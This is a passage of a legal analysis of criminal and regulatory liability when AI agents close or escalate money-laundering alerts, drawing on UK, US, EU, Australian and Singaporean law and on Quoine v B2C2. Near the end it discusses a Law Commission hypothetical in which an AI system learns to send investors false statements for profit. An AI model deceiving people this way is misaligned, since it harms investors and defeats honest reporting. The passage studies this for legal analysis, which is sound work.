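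An AI agent could supply the facts and the inferences, and could identify the possibility, but the definition also requires a person's realisation. If Parliament had adopted it, it would have largely settled that software alone cannot suspect. The Commission's recommendation leaves that question open, although its reliance on ordinary usage probably favours requiring a human to hold the suspicion.

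The Commission had also consulted on requiring "reasonable grounds to suspect" for every report, and on reading the phrase to require both the grounds and an actual suspicion. Of the 40 responses, 20 were in favour and 18 against. Supporters hoped for fewer and better reports. But an employee who missed obvious signs of laundering would no longer have had a duty to report. That would have been unfortunate where AI agents are involved, because reasonable grounds, which section 330 still includes as a separate alternative, are the only route to liability that does not require anyone to have actually known or suspected.

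### Reasonable grounds and information that nobody read

One could argue that knowledge and suspicion need a human mind but reasonable grounds do not. At 02:00, the bank's records contained the transfers through the mule account and a note pointing out the pattern. A reasonable person with that information would probably have suspected laundering. On this argument, it should not matter that only software had read the records.

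The wording of section 330 supports only part of the argument. The reasonable-grounds test does not require anyone to have suspected anything, but the information must have come to the accused, and the time for reporting runs from when it did. In *Regina v Lane and Another*, the case about funding terrorism, the Supreme Court likewise based the objective test on the information known to the accused. A clerk asleep at home at 02:00 had not received the agent's note just because it was on the bank's servers.

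A prosecutor might reply that the bank itself received the information. In British legislation, "person" includes a company unless the context shows otherwise. If the bank is the person, it arguably received the information when the transfers arrived, and so had reasonable grounds even if no employee was awake.

Other parts of section 330 make this reading awkward. The training defence applies to people whose employer failed to train them, and an internal report is one that the alleged offender makes in the course of employment. Supperstone described section 330 as applying to bank employees. The section could still apply to a company, because provisions written for employees could coexist with a duty on the bank itself, which has no employer but could report directly to the National Crime Agency. That argument is reasonable but far from certain, and it also depends on the rules about when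 information received by a company's systems counts as information the company has.

A prosecutor might have a stronger case against a human who received the information later. Suppose the agent puts the alerts it has closed into a supervisor's morning queue, and she scrolls past 300 of them without noticing the one about the mule account. The information has arguably come to her, though the Act does not define the phrase and her lawyer would say that an unopened entry has not come to anyone. If it did come to her, she could not rely only on having suspected nothing. She would need a reasonable excuse, or would have to show that the bank had failed to train her.

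This gives banks a perverse incentive to let the agent close alerts without staff seeing them. Staff who see the agent's findings risk prosecution under section 330 if they miss something, but if nobody sees them, there may be no one to prosecute under that section. A regulator could still take action over the bank's systems and controls, but that is separate from failing to report a particular customer.

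If the agent had instead emailed its note straight to the nominated officer, section 331 would fit badly, because its duty depends on a disclosure under section 330, and an internal disclosure of that kind comes from an employee. The officer would probably still have a duty under section 330 itself, since that section is not limited to junior staff and the information would have come to the officer in the course of the bank's business.

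The government can send banks an eligibility verification notice, which requires them to check accounts for signs that people receiving certain benefits may not qualify for them. Under an amendment in force since February 2026, a person does not commit an offence under section 330 by failing to report if the suspicion or the reasonable grounds depended on information obtained only by complying with such a notice. This exception would be pointless if such searches could never give anyone something to report, but it does not show that the duty can begin before a human sees the results.

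A bank commits one of the separate offences of handling criminal money if it transfers criminal property without first reporting it and obtaining consent. As the Court of Appeal explained in *Shah*, property is criminal property only if it comes from crime and the alleged offender knows or suspects that it does. Reasonable grounds for suspicion are not enough. If the agent's suspicion does not count and no human suspected anything, the bank did not commit this offence by sending the mule account's money abroad, however clear the pattern was.

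### Reporting duties on the institution

Other legal systems avoid some of these difficulties by placing the reporting duty on the institution. The American rule, 31 CFR 1020.320, requires a bank to report a transaction of at least $5,000 if the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that, for example, the money comes from illegal activity. The bank must also report a transaction that is out of character for the customer if, after examining the available facts, it knows of no reasonable explanation.

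Under this rule, nobody has to identify an employee who received the information. If the bank in the example were American and the sums were large enough, its transaction records would surely count as available facts. The bank would have a weak case if it argued that it had no reason to suspect the customer because only its software had examined them.

Australia also puts the duty on the institution, but its wording is less suited to AI agents. Under section 41 of the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Act 2006, a business must report when it "suspects on reasonable grounds" that a customer or transaction is connected with crime. The business must have both a suspicion and reasonable grounds for it, much like the test on which the Law Commission consulted. A bank could therefore admit that it had excellent grounds but deny that it suspected anything. That denial would be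 more plausible in Australia than in England because Australia's High Court has described suspicion as apprehension or mistrust.

The European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation (2024/1624) will apply from 10 July 2027. Under Article 69, a bank must report when it knows, suspects or has reasonable grounds to suspect that money is the proceeds of crime, whatever the amount. Article 76(5) allows banks to make decisions by automated means, including AI systems, subject to conditions. One is that a human must intervene meaningfully in certain decisions, such as whether to accept a customer, carry out a one-off transaction, or increase or reduce the checks on a customer.

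A decision not to report a customer is not on that list. The list includes some decisions about maintaining a customer relationship, but it would be a stretch to count every closed alert as one of those because the account stays open. So a European bank could probably let its agent close the mule-account alert at 02:00 without breaching the human-intervention requirement. The bank could still breach Article 69 by failing to report, if the transfers had given it reasonable grounds to suspect the customer.

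## When an automated alert becomes a reportable suspicion

An American bank generally has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report, counted from the "initial detection" of facts that may be a basis for filing. American regulators have said that an ordinary automated alert does not start this period. Read literally, "initial detection" could include such an alert, and if the bank in the mule-account example were American, its 30 days might then have begun at 02:00. The regulators' reasons make sense when software flags transactions for people to examine, but they are harder to apply when an AI agent also does the examining.

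### From transaction to report

American bank examiners work from a manual by the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a body made up of financial regulators. The chapter on suspicious activity, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, covers the whole process. (BSA stands for the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American statute on the subject.) A transaction typically goes through these steps before it becomes a report:

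1. Monitoring software compares the transaction with fixed rules, or with the customer's history and the behaviour of similar customers, and often gives it a score.
2. If the result crosses a threshold that the bank has chosen, the software produces an alert.
3. A reviewer closes the alert or escalates it to an investigator.
4. The investigator researches the customer and recommends whether to report.
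5. A decision maker, who may be one person or a committee, decides.
6. The bank files the report and keeps monitoring the account.

The bank's settings determine which transactions reach the second step. FFIEC gives the example of a filter that flags only cash transactions above $10,000 in a day. Banks have to report those transactions anyway, so people with something to hide often deposit slightly less, and the filter misses those deposits.

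### When the 30 days begin

According to the October 2008 *SAR Activity Review*, a bank's 30 days to file a report begin only when somebody has carried out an appropriate review and determined that the transaction is suspicious. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that administers the reporting rules, says in this guidance that a system flagging a transaction for review does not count as initial detection. An inheritance or the sale of a house can trigger an alert just because it is unusual for that customer. A bank that cannot identify a suspect gets up to 60 days.

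FinCEN illustrates this with three cases. In the first, a customer deposits $9,900 on each of two business days, and a teller notifies an analyst. The analyst decides that the customer is probably splitting cash deposits to avoid the $10,000 reporting rule, an offence called structuring, and refers the matter to an investigator. The 30 days run from the analyst's decision.

In the second case, an automated system flags large wire transfers by an import and export business. The officer who sees the alert cannot tell whether the transfers are suspicious, and an investigator spends ten days finding out. The 30 days start when the investigation ends.

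The third case begins with an alert about money orders that a customer bought at several places on the same day. The officer reviewing it remains undecided for more than a week, until the customer sends money to a high-risk country and says something alarming to an employee. The 30 days run from the decision the officer makes after hearing about that conversation.

This guidance departs somewhat from the regulation's wording. In the second case, the system had detected the relevant transfers at least ten days before the investigator understood them. The guidance is also hard to reconcile with the objective part of the American test, under which a bank must report if it has "reason to suspect". A bank can have reason to suspect a customer before any employee reaches that conclusion. Under FinCEN's approach, the objective test helps determine whether the bank must report, but the deadline depends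 on when somebody reached a conclusion.

A bank cannot postpone the deadline forever by reaching no conclusion, because FFIEC expects it to finish its review within a reasonable time. What is reasonable depends on the facts and on how effective the bank's procedures are. A question-and-answer column in the ABA Banking Journal (2017) told a bank that its real problem was that employees had been aware of a problem and had not taken the appropriate steps, rather than when the deadline started to run.

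### An agent that reaches a conclusion in seconds

An AI agent can receive an alert, collect the customer's records, search for news about them and write a conclusion in seconds. It is unclear whether the agent is more like the analyst in FinCEN's first case, whose decision starts the filing clock, or the automated system in the second, whose output does not.

The reporting deadline can differ by weeks depending on whose conclusion counts. Suppose an agent escalates a case on 1 March, concluding that the account is probably a mule account, and an investigator first opens the file on 25 March and agrees. The bank must report by 31 March if the agent's conclusion starts the reporting period, but has until 24 April if only the investigator's conclusion can start it.

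The guidance gives the bank a reasonable argument for the later date, because FinCEN treated the output of automated systems as something for people to review, and a person made every determination in its examples. But those examples suggest that the person's position matters less than what the person decided. The reporting period starts when an analyst decides that a case is suspicious, even though an investigator still has to look at it, but not when the analyst merely passes the case on.

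The purpose of the guidance favours the earlier date, because FinCEN allowed the extra time for research and the agent in this example had finished the research on 1 March. The bank's argument would be especially weak if the bank also let the agent close alerts without human review. It would then be treating the agent's work as an appropriate review when the agent cleared a customer, but as only a flag when it did not.

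A bank could try to avoid the problem by instructing its agent to write "refer for review" and never "suspicious". That might well delay the start of the 30-day filing period, since in FinCEN's example, an analyst who refers a case without making a formal determination does not start it. But the bank would still have to complete its review within a reasonable time, and it would struggle to explain why a file that needed no further research had spent 24 days in a queue.

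In the mule-account example, the agent closed the alert, so under FinCEN's approach nobody had determined that the activity was suspicious and the 30 days never began. The bank might still have broken its duty to report, because the transfers may have given it reason to suspect the customer. FFIEC calls the decision to report an "inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners not to criticise a bank for failing to report if it followed its established process, unless the failure was significant or there is evidence of bad faith. A closure by software may not deserve the same leniency, because nobody exercised the judgment that examiners are supposed to respect.

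### How often an alert is right

Regulators have good reason not to treat an alert as a suspicion. Suppose one in every 1,000 accounts is used for laundering, and the bank's software flags 90% of those accounts but also 5% of the innocent ones. About 98% of the flagged accounts would then be innocent.

Out of 100,000 accounts, 100 are used for laundering and the software flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 innocent accounts. Only 90 of the 5,085 alerts are therefore correct, so the chance that a flagged customer is laundering money is about 1.8%. The software is fairly accurate, but nearly all the alerts are for innocent customers because there are so many more of them.

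The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability. The software is 18 times as likely to flag a laundering account as an innocent one (90% divided by 5%). Before the alert, the odds of laundering were 1 to 999. The alert multiplies those odds by 18, which gives 18 to 999, or roughly 1 to 55.

A second check multiplies the odds of laundering again. Suppose a reviewer escalates 80% of the laundering accounts that reach her and 10% of the innocent ones, and an investigator with fresh evidence has the same rates on the cases she escalates.

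| Stage | Laundering accounts remaining | Innocent accounts remaining | Chance that a remaining account is used for laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| After the alert | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| After the second check | 72 | about 500 | 12.6% |
| After the third check | about 58 | about 50 | 54% |

The price of this improvement is that the bank now misses 42 of the 100 laundering accounts, compared with 10 after the first stage.

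The calculation also assumes that each check's errors are independent of the others. If the reviewer looks at the same transfers as the software and is misled by the same innocent patterns, the chance of laundering may stay close to 1.8% however many times she checks. This is a particular problem for AI agents. Having the same model or a similar one review a conclusion adds much less evidence than having a reviewer telephone the customer and ask what the money is for.

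### Whether 1.8% is more than fanciful

The Court of Appeal in *Da Silva* did not say what percentage makes a possibility more than fanciful. In ordinary speech a one in 56 chance is not fanciful, and few people would board an aeroplane with a one in 56 chance of crashing. An employee who sees the alert and thinks this customer may well be one of the 90 probably has a suspicion in the English sense. Another employee with the same figures might think the alert is almost certainly another false alarm, and never seriously consider that the customer might be a criminal. Because the test is subjective, the first employee could have a suspicion and the second none.

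Whether the alert gives reasonable grounds for suspicion depends on what a reasonable person would conclude from it. Someone who knew that about 55 in every 56 alerts were false alarms would probably want to look at the account before suspecting anyone. The High Court of Australia accepted in *George v Rockett* that a reason to look into something can fall short of a reason to suspect it, and this alert seems a good example. The American guidance treats alerts the same way. If a 1.8% chance of laundering were enough on its own, the bank would have to report 4,995 innocent customers to report 90 launderers.

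A percentage probably cannot settle the question. In the example, the reviewer clears about 4,500 innocent accounts and 18 laundering ones, so a customer she has cleared still has about a 0.4% chance of laundering money, four times the chance for a customer picked at random. Yet nobody would say that the bank must suspect every customer it has investigated and cleared. Suspicion seems to depend on whether the remaining possibility of laundering rests on something about this customer that the bank has not explained.

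The agent's note about the mule account therefore deserves more weight than the alert that prompted it. The agent had identified a pattern of many small payments in and one large payment abroad, and any explanation of that pattern would have to rest on facts about this customer. If the agent had found one, such as a collection for a relative's medical treatment, it could reasonably have closed the alert. If it had closed the alert only because most alerts are false, it would have ignored the pattern it had just found.

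### How well AI models review alerts

The value of a second check depends on its accuracy. In December 2026 Bretton AI, a company that sells AI compliance services to banks, released L1 AML Bench, which tested 14 leading AI models on first-line reviews of money-laundering alerts. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reports that a model passed a case only if it made the correct escalation decision and produced an accurate record that would support the decision. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, passed 43% of the cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 37% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 34%.

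The models reached the same decision as human analysts in 65% of attempts, but they supported it with an adequate record in only 28%. More than half of the matching decisions therefore lacked an adequate record. The average pass rate fell to 13% in cases with ten or more counterparties (the people and companies on the other side of the customer's transactions). In 24 of the 79 cases, every model failed.

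The 65% figure is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of cases. If half of the cases called for escalation, a model that guessed at random would agree with the analysts about 50% of the time. The analysts may also have been wrong in some cases or disagreed with each other about the hard ones.

If a bank's agent were right about 65% of laundering accounts and 65% of innocent ones, an escalation would raise the chance that an account was laundering money from 1.8% to only about 3.2%. The agent would also close the alerts on 35% of the laundering accounts that reached it, which is 31 or 32 of the 90 in the example. This is only an illustration, because the benchmark measured agreement with analysts and the models may have done better on one kind of case than on the other.

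Randall reports that 8 of the 14 models missed necessary escalations more often than they wrongly escalated harmless activity. A wrong escalation takes some of an investigator's time, but she will probably find the mistake. If the agent closes an alert it should have escalated, perhaps no one will look at the case again.

For 11 of the 14 models, at least 70% of the wrong decisions came from errors of judgment, and the rest came from errors about the data. A supervisor can find a wrong date or amount by comparing the agent's summary with the bank's records. But if the agent has listed every warning sign correctly and then drawn the wrong conclusion, the supervisor has to think through the case herself, which is the work the bank bought the agent to save. *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks* (Karataev, 2026) argues that compliance now depends less on getting information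 faster than on recognising when not to trust a machine's output. The benchmark results suggest that supervisors will find this difficult if they only skim the agent's work.

Bretton AI's findings call for some caution because the company sells specialised systems and may benefit from poor results for general-purpose models. Those systems might also perform better than a model on its own. But another evaluation produced similar results. *Best LLMs gets 1 in 3 financial crime risk ratings wrong* (O'Donoghue, 2026) describes a test in which Cove Labs, a firm that specialises in evaluating AI models, gave models from four leading providers 110 fraud scenarios written by experts. Even the best model got about one in three risk ratings wrong.

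The two tests make it hard for a bank to claim, without testing its own system, that an agent's decision to close an alert is as good as a careful analyst's. Neither test shows that people would do better on a busy day with hundreds of alerts to clear.

### How agents and people divide the work

Compliance companies commonly divide investigations into a first level of routine alert review and a second level for the complicated cases that reviewers escalate. When Bretton AI (2026) introduced a product for second-level investigations, it said its agents completed first-level reviews but the most complex cases needed an experienced investigator's judgment. The product was a workspace where people would lead the investigation with help from agents.

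The boundary is not very firm, even in one company's marketing. Bretton AI's *AI agents for financial crime compliance* advertises full automation of both levels, with agents handling the investigation from data gathering onwards. A bank's lawyers would need to know which features the bank had switched on, because that determines whether any human looked at a given customer.

Under the first arrangement, investigators see only the alerts that the agent escalates. This uses their time efficiently, but nobody reviews the alerts that the agent closes, and the mule account was among those. A bank could correct for this by having investigators review a sample of closed alerts, and it would do better to choose the sample deliberately than at random. If 18 of 4,500 closed alerts involved laundering accounts, a random sample of 200 would on average contain fewer than one of them. The bank could instead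 select, for instance, closed alerts in which the agent's own notes mention a known criminal pattern.

Another possibility is to check every case. Bretton AI's *AI-native managed services for AML* promises quality control on 100% of cases and says ordinary outsourcing firms sample 5% to 15%. Whether this is better than checking a careful sample depends on who or what does the checking. A second model prone to the same errors as the first could approve every alert the first wrongly closed.

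### Reports that software files by itself

In the *Shah* litigation in 2010, the Court of Appeal found it almost impossible to imagine a report with no human input. Nine years later, an American bank asked its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), to approve something very close to that. The bank proposed to automate both the identification and the reporting of possible structuring, and the OCC responded in *Interpretive Letter #1166* (2019). According to Treliant's *Greenlighting Bank's AML Automation Proposal*, the bank wanted to eliminate human investigation in these cases and apparently planned for software to find the transactions and write the narrative part of the report.

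The OCC agreed that the plan was consistent with the law. According to Covington's *OCC Issues Interpretive Guidance on Automation of Certain SAR Filings* (2019), the plan included safeguards to send higher-risk transactions to human reviewers, and the OCC said it would examine how well these safeguards worked while the bank developed and introduced the system. The OCC declined the bank's request for regulatory relief during the trial.

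The OCC's answer shows that an American regulator was willing to accept reports even though no individual had formed a suspicion. Structuring is unusually well suited to automation, however, because much of the evidence is in the deposits themselves. The evidence of fraud or corruption is more varied, so the answer does not show that a bank could automate reports about those crimes.

American banks are also better protected against lawsuits like Shah's. HSBC had to prove that somebody had suspected him. According to the FFIEC, US federal law protects a bank from civil liability for reporting a possible violation to the authorities, even when the report is voluntary and the sum is below the reporting threshold. A bank whose software wrongly reported an innocent customer would therefore probably never have to prove that a person had suspected anything.

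### FinCEN's 2025 answers on reporting

In October 2025, FinCEN and the federal banking regulators published *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*, which answers four common questions about reporting. The answers did not change the law, but two are directly relevant to automated systems.

The first concerns deposits just under $10,000, which a bank must report only if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer designed them to avoid the cash-reporting rule. A shop might deposit $9,900 because that was what it took that day. This requirement is hard to reconcile with FinCEN's own example from 2008, in which the analyst seems to have had little evidence except two deposits of $9,900. The two positions are compatible only if the analyst was entitled to infer the customer's purpose from the pattern but the bank was not obliged to.

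Under the answer, software can flag a matching pattern without the bank having reason to suspect the purpose behind it. FinCEN added that the answer should not conflict with the OCC's letter or with a bank's ability to use suitably tailored automated monitoring. A bank may therefore automate its structuring reports, but it does not have to report every customer whose deposits match the pattern.

FinCEN also answered that a bank need not document a decision not to report, and that if it chooses to, a short statement will usually be enough. This was presumably meant to save analysts' time, but an agent can record its reasons in very little time, and its notes may be the only evidence of why it closed an alert. If a bank told its agent not to keep notes on closed alerts, it would be much harder to establish later what the agent had found. FFIEC's manual still advises banks to document these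 decisions, though it now refers examiners to FinCEN's answers as the most current guidance.

FinCEN also confirmed that a bank need not separately review a customer after reporting them, and may rely on its ordinary monitoring if that monitoring is reasonably designed. Banks that prefer a fixed schedule can count from the day they detect the facts, report by day 30, treat the following 90 days as a single period and file a further report by day 150. That schedule could help a bank whose agent examines accounts every night, because the agent might otherwise reach a new conclusion about the same customer each day.

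### The proposal to give credit for using AI

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a wider reform of the programmes that banks must maintain against money laundering. Under its *Proposed Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution AML/CFT Programs* (2026), the bureau's director would consider several factors before taking enforcement action against a bank, including whether the bank uses innovative tools, such as AI, that demonstrate the effectiveness of its programme. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Proposes New Rule AML/CFT Programs* (2026) notes that the proposal expressly discusses machine learning and generative AI.

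The rule was still a proposal when BDO reported on it after the comment period closed on 9 June 2026. FinCEN had announced no target date for a final version, and banks would have about 12 months to comply once it took effect.

Under this wording, a bank gets credit for AI that demonstrates effectiveness, so buying an agent should not be enough. The bank would presumably have to show how many laundering accounts its agent finds and how many it wrongly clears. The bank could test the agent on old cases that ended in convictions, but those would include few launderers who escaped detection.

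Under the proposal, FinCEN would also generally take no enforcement action against a bank that had designed its programme properly, unless the bank had a significant or systemic failure to carry it out. One analyst wrongly closing one alert is unlikely to meet that threshold, but an AI agent may close every alert of the same kind for the same bad reason. If the agent had misread the mule account because it gives little weight to small payments, it would probably have misread hundreds of similar accounts that month, and the bank could find it hard to call the failure isolated.

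A 2020 statute requires that the duty to establish, maintain and enforce the programme remain with "persons in the United States" who are accessible to regulators and subject to their oversight (FinCEN, 2026). An AI agent is not a person, so it could not hold that duty. But the statute does not require a person to look at each alert, so a bank could comply by making an officer in the United States responsible for an agent that reviews accounts.

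## Actual knowledge, constructive knowledge, wilful blindness and recklessness

An officer responsible for a bank's AI agent might never read what it writes. Whether the officer or the bank still "knows" what the agent found depends on the kind of knowledge the law requires. Actual knowledge is awareness of a fact. Constructive knowledge is knowledge the law treats people as having because they should have found out the fact. Wilfully blind people deliberately avoid confirming something they believe is probably true, and reckless people are aware of a risk and unreasonably take it. Of the four, only constructive knowledge requires no awareness in anyone's mind.

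### What the defendant thought

The US False Claims Act makes anyone who "knowingly" submits a false claim for government money liable. The Act defines "knowingly" to include three states of mind, which the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023):

1. Actual knowledge: the defendant is aware that the claim is false.
2. Deliberate ignorance: the defendant is aware of a substantial risk that the claim is false and intentionally avoids taking steps to find out.
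3. Reckless disregard: the defendant is conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the claim is false and submits it anyway.

The defendants were two pharmacy chains, SuperValu and Safeway. American public health programmes often cap what they pay for a drug at the pharmacy's "usual and customary" price. The whistleblowers who sued alleged that both chains ran discount schemes for years but reported their higher retail prices. There was evidence that the companies believed the discounted prices were the usual ones. A lower court ruled for the chains anyway, because a reasonable person could have read "usual and customary" in their favour. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reasoning. It held that the Act is concerned with what the defendants thought when they submitted their claims, not with what somebody else might reasonably have thought.

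The subjective test hurt the pharmacies, but it could protect a company that leaves its claims to software. Suppose a chain's AI agent prepares the claims and writes in its log that most customers pay less than the reported price. If no employee reads the log, it is irrelevant what a reasonable person would have concluded from it, just as a reasonable person's reading of "usual and customary" was irrelevant in *Schutte*. If an employee finds the entry a month later, that does not make the earlier claims knowingly false, although the company would risk liability if it kept submitting claims at that price.

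The second and third states of mind are more dangerous for such a company because they require awareness only of a risk. If a January test showed that one in five of the agent's claims was wrong, the managers who saw the result were aware of a substantial risk in every claim the agent prepared in February, including those nobody read.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Judges in Singapore had to decide what a company knew about contracts that its software made overnight. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its software, the Quoter Program, made about 98% of the exchange's market-making trades. A market-maker keeps offering to buy and sell so that other people can trade. B2C2 also made markets on the exchange, using software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, wrote almost all of.

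B2C2's software normally worked out its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Boonen realised that the list of orders might one day be empty, which would leave the software with no number to start from. He therefore gave it a fallback price for selling ether, one of the two currencies involved, of 10 bitcoin each. The Singapore Court of Appeal, in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), described what happened next:

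1. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the necessary changes to the Quoter Program. The program could no longer read prices on other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin.
2. By 19 April the existing orders had almost run out.
3. The exchange's software calculated from the few remaining orders that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. It automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available.
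4. B2C2's software, which now had too few orders to read, offered ether at about the fallback price. Those offers became the cheapest on the exchange, and the customers' orders matched them.

The result was 13 trades at about 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. B2C2 received roughly 3,093 bitcoin for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoin at that rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

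Quoine argued that the trades were never binding because the two customers were mistaken about the price. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows of the mistake. In an earlier case, a website offered laser printers for $66 instead of $3,854, and the courts refused to enforce the sales to buyers who had realised that the price was an error. If the other party did not know of the mistake but ought to have known, a court can set the contract aside only if that party also behaved unconscionably.

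The printer buyers knew about the mistake when they placed their orders, whereas nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades with Quoine's customers until they were over.

### The programmer's knowledge

The Singapore International Commercial Court (2019), which tried the case, compared B2C2's software to a kitchen blender. The judge said such programs "have no mind of their own" and do only what someone has programmed them to do. He would consider the knowledge of the cook who switches on a blender, but he thought the relevant person for trading software was whoever had caused it to work as it did. He therefore considered what Boonen knew when he wrote the relevant part of the program.

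On appeal, four of the five judges agreed that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, but they would also consider what the programmer, or the person running the program, knew after the programming was finished, up to the time the contract was made. Otherwise a trader could discover a mistake after the programming was finished, leave the software running to exploit it, and claim to have known nothing.

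Academic critics of the trial decision had objected that a programmer cannot know about a mistake that nobody has made yet. The majority replied that knowing about a type of mistake is enough. They asked whether Boonen knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of such mistakes.

They concluded that he was not. Boonen had set the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had lowered it twice, from a very high figure to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. He thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at that price, and he had not considered customers who traded with borrowed money. He also did not know that the Quoter Program had failed. When he saw the trades the next morning, he emailed Quoine under the subject line "Major Quoine database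 breakdown", but the contracts had already been made. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

The ruling on knowledge is a slightly weaker precedent than it looks, because the majority considered Boonen's knowledge on the assumption that there had been a relevant mistake. The majority had already decided that the customers were wrong about how the exchange would behave, rather than about a term of the contracts, and that was probably enough to defeat the main version of Quoine's defence.

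### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He thought the majority's test was almost impossible to meet, because Boonen would have had to foresee these particular trades or believe in advance that every trade at his fallback price would be a mistake. In an ordinary case, a court considers the state of the market when the contract was made, and a trader who sees an absurd price in a normal market knows that something has gone wrong. The majority disregarded the state of the market because the software could not be conscious of it.

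Lord Mance proposed asking what a reasonable trader would have thought if they had known what was actually happening. He thought the answer was obvious, because Boonen had reached it himself by 6.15 the next morning. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords" and that people who use them have not agreed to accept whatever an obvious malfunction produces. He would have given relief only under the more flexible rules of equity, which allow a court to protect innocent third parties. Nobody had suggested that reversing the trades would harm B2C2 or anyone else.

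The majority thought it artificial to imagine a human reviewing the trades, because the parties had chosen to trade through algorithms and had not bargained for a right to review the results. That is a serious argument about a contract, but it has little force when Parliament imposes a duty. For example, a bank has no agreement with the police that it may monitor its customers with software and not report what the software detects.

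Lord Mance's test would produce a different answer in the mule-account case. A reasonable banker who knew about the small transfers, the payment abroad and the agent's note would very probably have suspected laundering. But Lord Mance was deciding whether a company should keep a windfall. If a court used his test to convict someone, it would punish that person for a suspicion nobody had, even though Parliament required actual suspicion.

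### When nobody wrote the plan

The majority's approach works for B2C2's software because Boonen had anticipated an empty list of orders and decided how the program should respond, so a court could ask why he made that decision. The majority stressed that the software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output.

Determinism alone does not explain why the approach works, because an engineer can make a language model give almost the same answer every time without choosing that answer. Nobody who built the bank's agent decided that it should close an alert about this customer after comparing the account to a mule account. If a court asked its builders why it did so, they would have to investigate like anyone else.

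The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce used this difference to define AI in its draft legal statement on liability for AI harms. CMS's *UKJT consultation* reports that the draft defined AI as autonomous technology, meaning that its output is hard to predict from its input, its reasoning is opaque, and users have limited control over what it produces. A programmer's state of mind reveals least about a particular output under those conditions. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* describes the resulting gap in the law of mistake, where it is unclear whose mental state matters when no human was involved at the time. The trial judge in *Quoine* anticipated this problem and declined to say what the law would be for a computer with "a mind of its own".

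It also helped that Boonen was the programmer, a director of the company and the software's user, so nobody had to choose between those roles. The Law Commission points out that separate companies may prepare an AI system's data, develop the model, adapt it to a task and build the surrounding software, before another company uses the system. The engineers who trained the model behind the bank's agent may know nothing about the bank, and the compliance manager who wrote the agent's instructions may not know how the model was trained.

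Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, think such difficulties are exaggerated. They argue that existing systems, however sophisticated, have no true autonomy, and that the law should treat them as instruments that extend their users' acts. This is a sensible way to decide who made a contract or closed an alert, but it is less helpful for deciding what somebody knew, because an instrument can carry out its user's decision without the user learning anything. If the agent is the bank's instrument, then the bank closed the alert, but it doesn't follow that the bank suspected the customer.

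The part of the *Quoine* rule that the majority added on appeal is more useful for AI agents, because it lets a court consider what the people running the agent learned while it was running. If a manager discovers in March that the agent closes every alert about small payments and does nothing about it until June, the court doesn't need to establish what the engineers knew.

### Constructive knowledge

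A court deciding whether someone had constructive knowledge can avoid most of these difficulties. In *Quoine*, the majority said it would ask whether a reasonable person in the party's position would have known of the mistake. If a reasonable company would have read its agent's warnings, a company that didn't read them may have constructive knowledge of their contents, even if none of its employees knew of them.

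What a reasonable company would read is still open to argument. It would presumably open a message marked "urgent: probable fraud". It might not read 5,000 routine notes a week, because it would then gain little from having the agent. A company could also argue that the agent had buried the important fact on page 40 of a log.

Constructive knowledge also isn't enough under the False Claims Act or the Singaporean rule that makes a contract void for mistake. Where Singaporean judges do accept constructive knowledge of a mistake, they also require unconscionable conduct. In the printer case, they held that such conduct must depend on what the party really knew, because people can't act unconscionably if they don't know the facts that would make their conduct unconscionable. (Lord Mance thought this was hard to reconcile with accepting constructive knowledge at all.) A company might therefore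 keep the benefit of a contract if only its AI agent noticed the customer's mistake.

### False letters to investors

The Law Commission's example of the AI system that learned to send investors false statements concerns section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012. A person commits an offence under that section if they make a false statement, knowing that it is false or being reckless about whether it is, and either intend it to persuade someone to enter into certain financial agreements or are reckless about whether it may do so.

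The Commission assumes that the company "made" the statements. Knowledge is hard to prove because no employee knew of any false statement, and the Commission thinks that recklessness might also be hard to prove. To be reckless, the company must have been aware of a risk that the system would send false statements and unreasonably taken it. The company knew that the system was writing letters but not what any particular letter said. If the developers had tested the system carefully, the company might have considered false statements very unlikely, or never foreseen that the system would learn to deceive people. If neither knowledge nor recklessness can be proved, nobody has committed the offence, even though investors have lost money because of false statements.

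The argument about knowledge is convincing. Suppose the system sends 10,000 letters, each with a 0.1% chance of containing a false statement. The company can expect about ten false letters and be almost certain that there is at least one. But it can know that some letters are probably false without knowing that the letter to a particular investor is false.

The argument about recklessness is less convincing. It is strongest if the company had to foresee that its system would learn to deceive investors for profit, but the offence is about whether the statements were true, so the system's reason for making a false one shouldn't matter. A company that knows AI systems routinely make up credible-looking information is aware of some risk that any given letter contains a false statement, just as someone who throws bricks off a bridge without looking is aware of a risk to drivers he hasn't seen.

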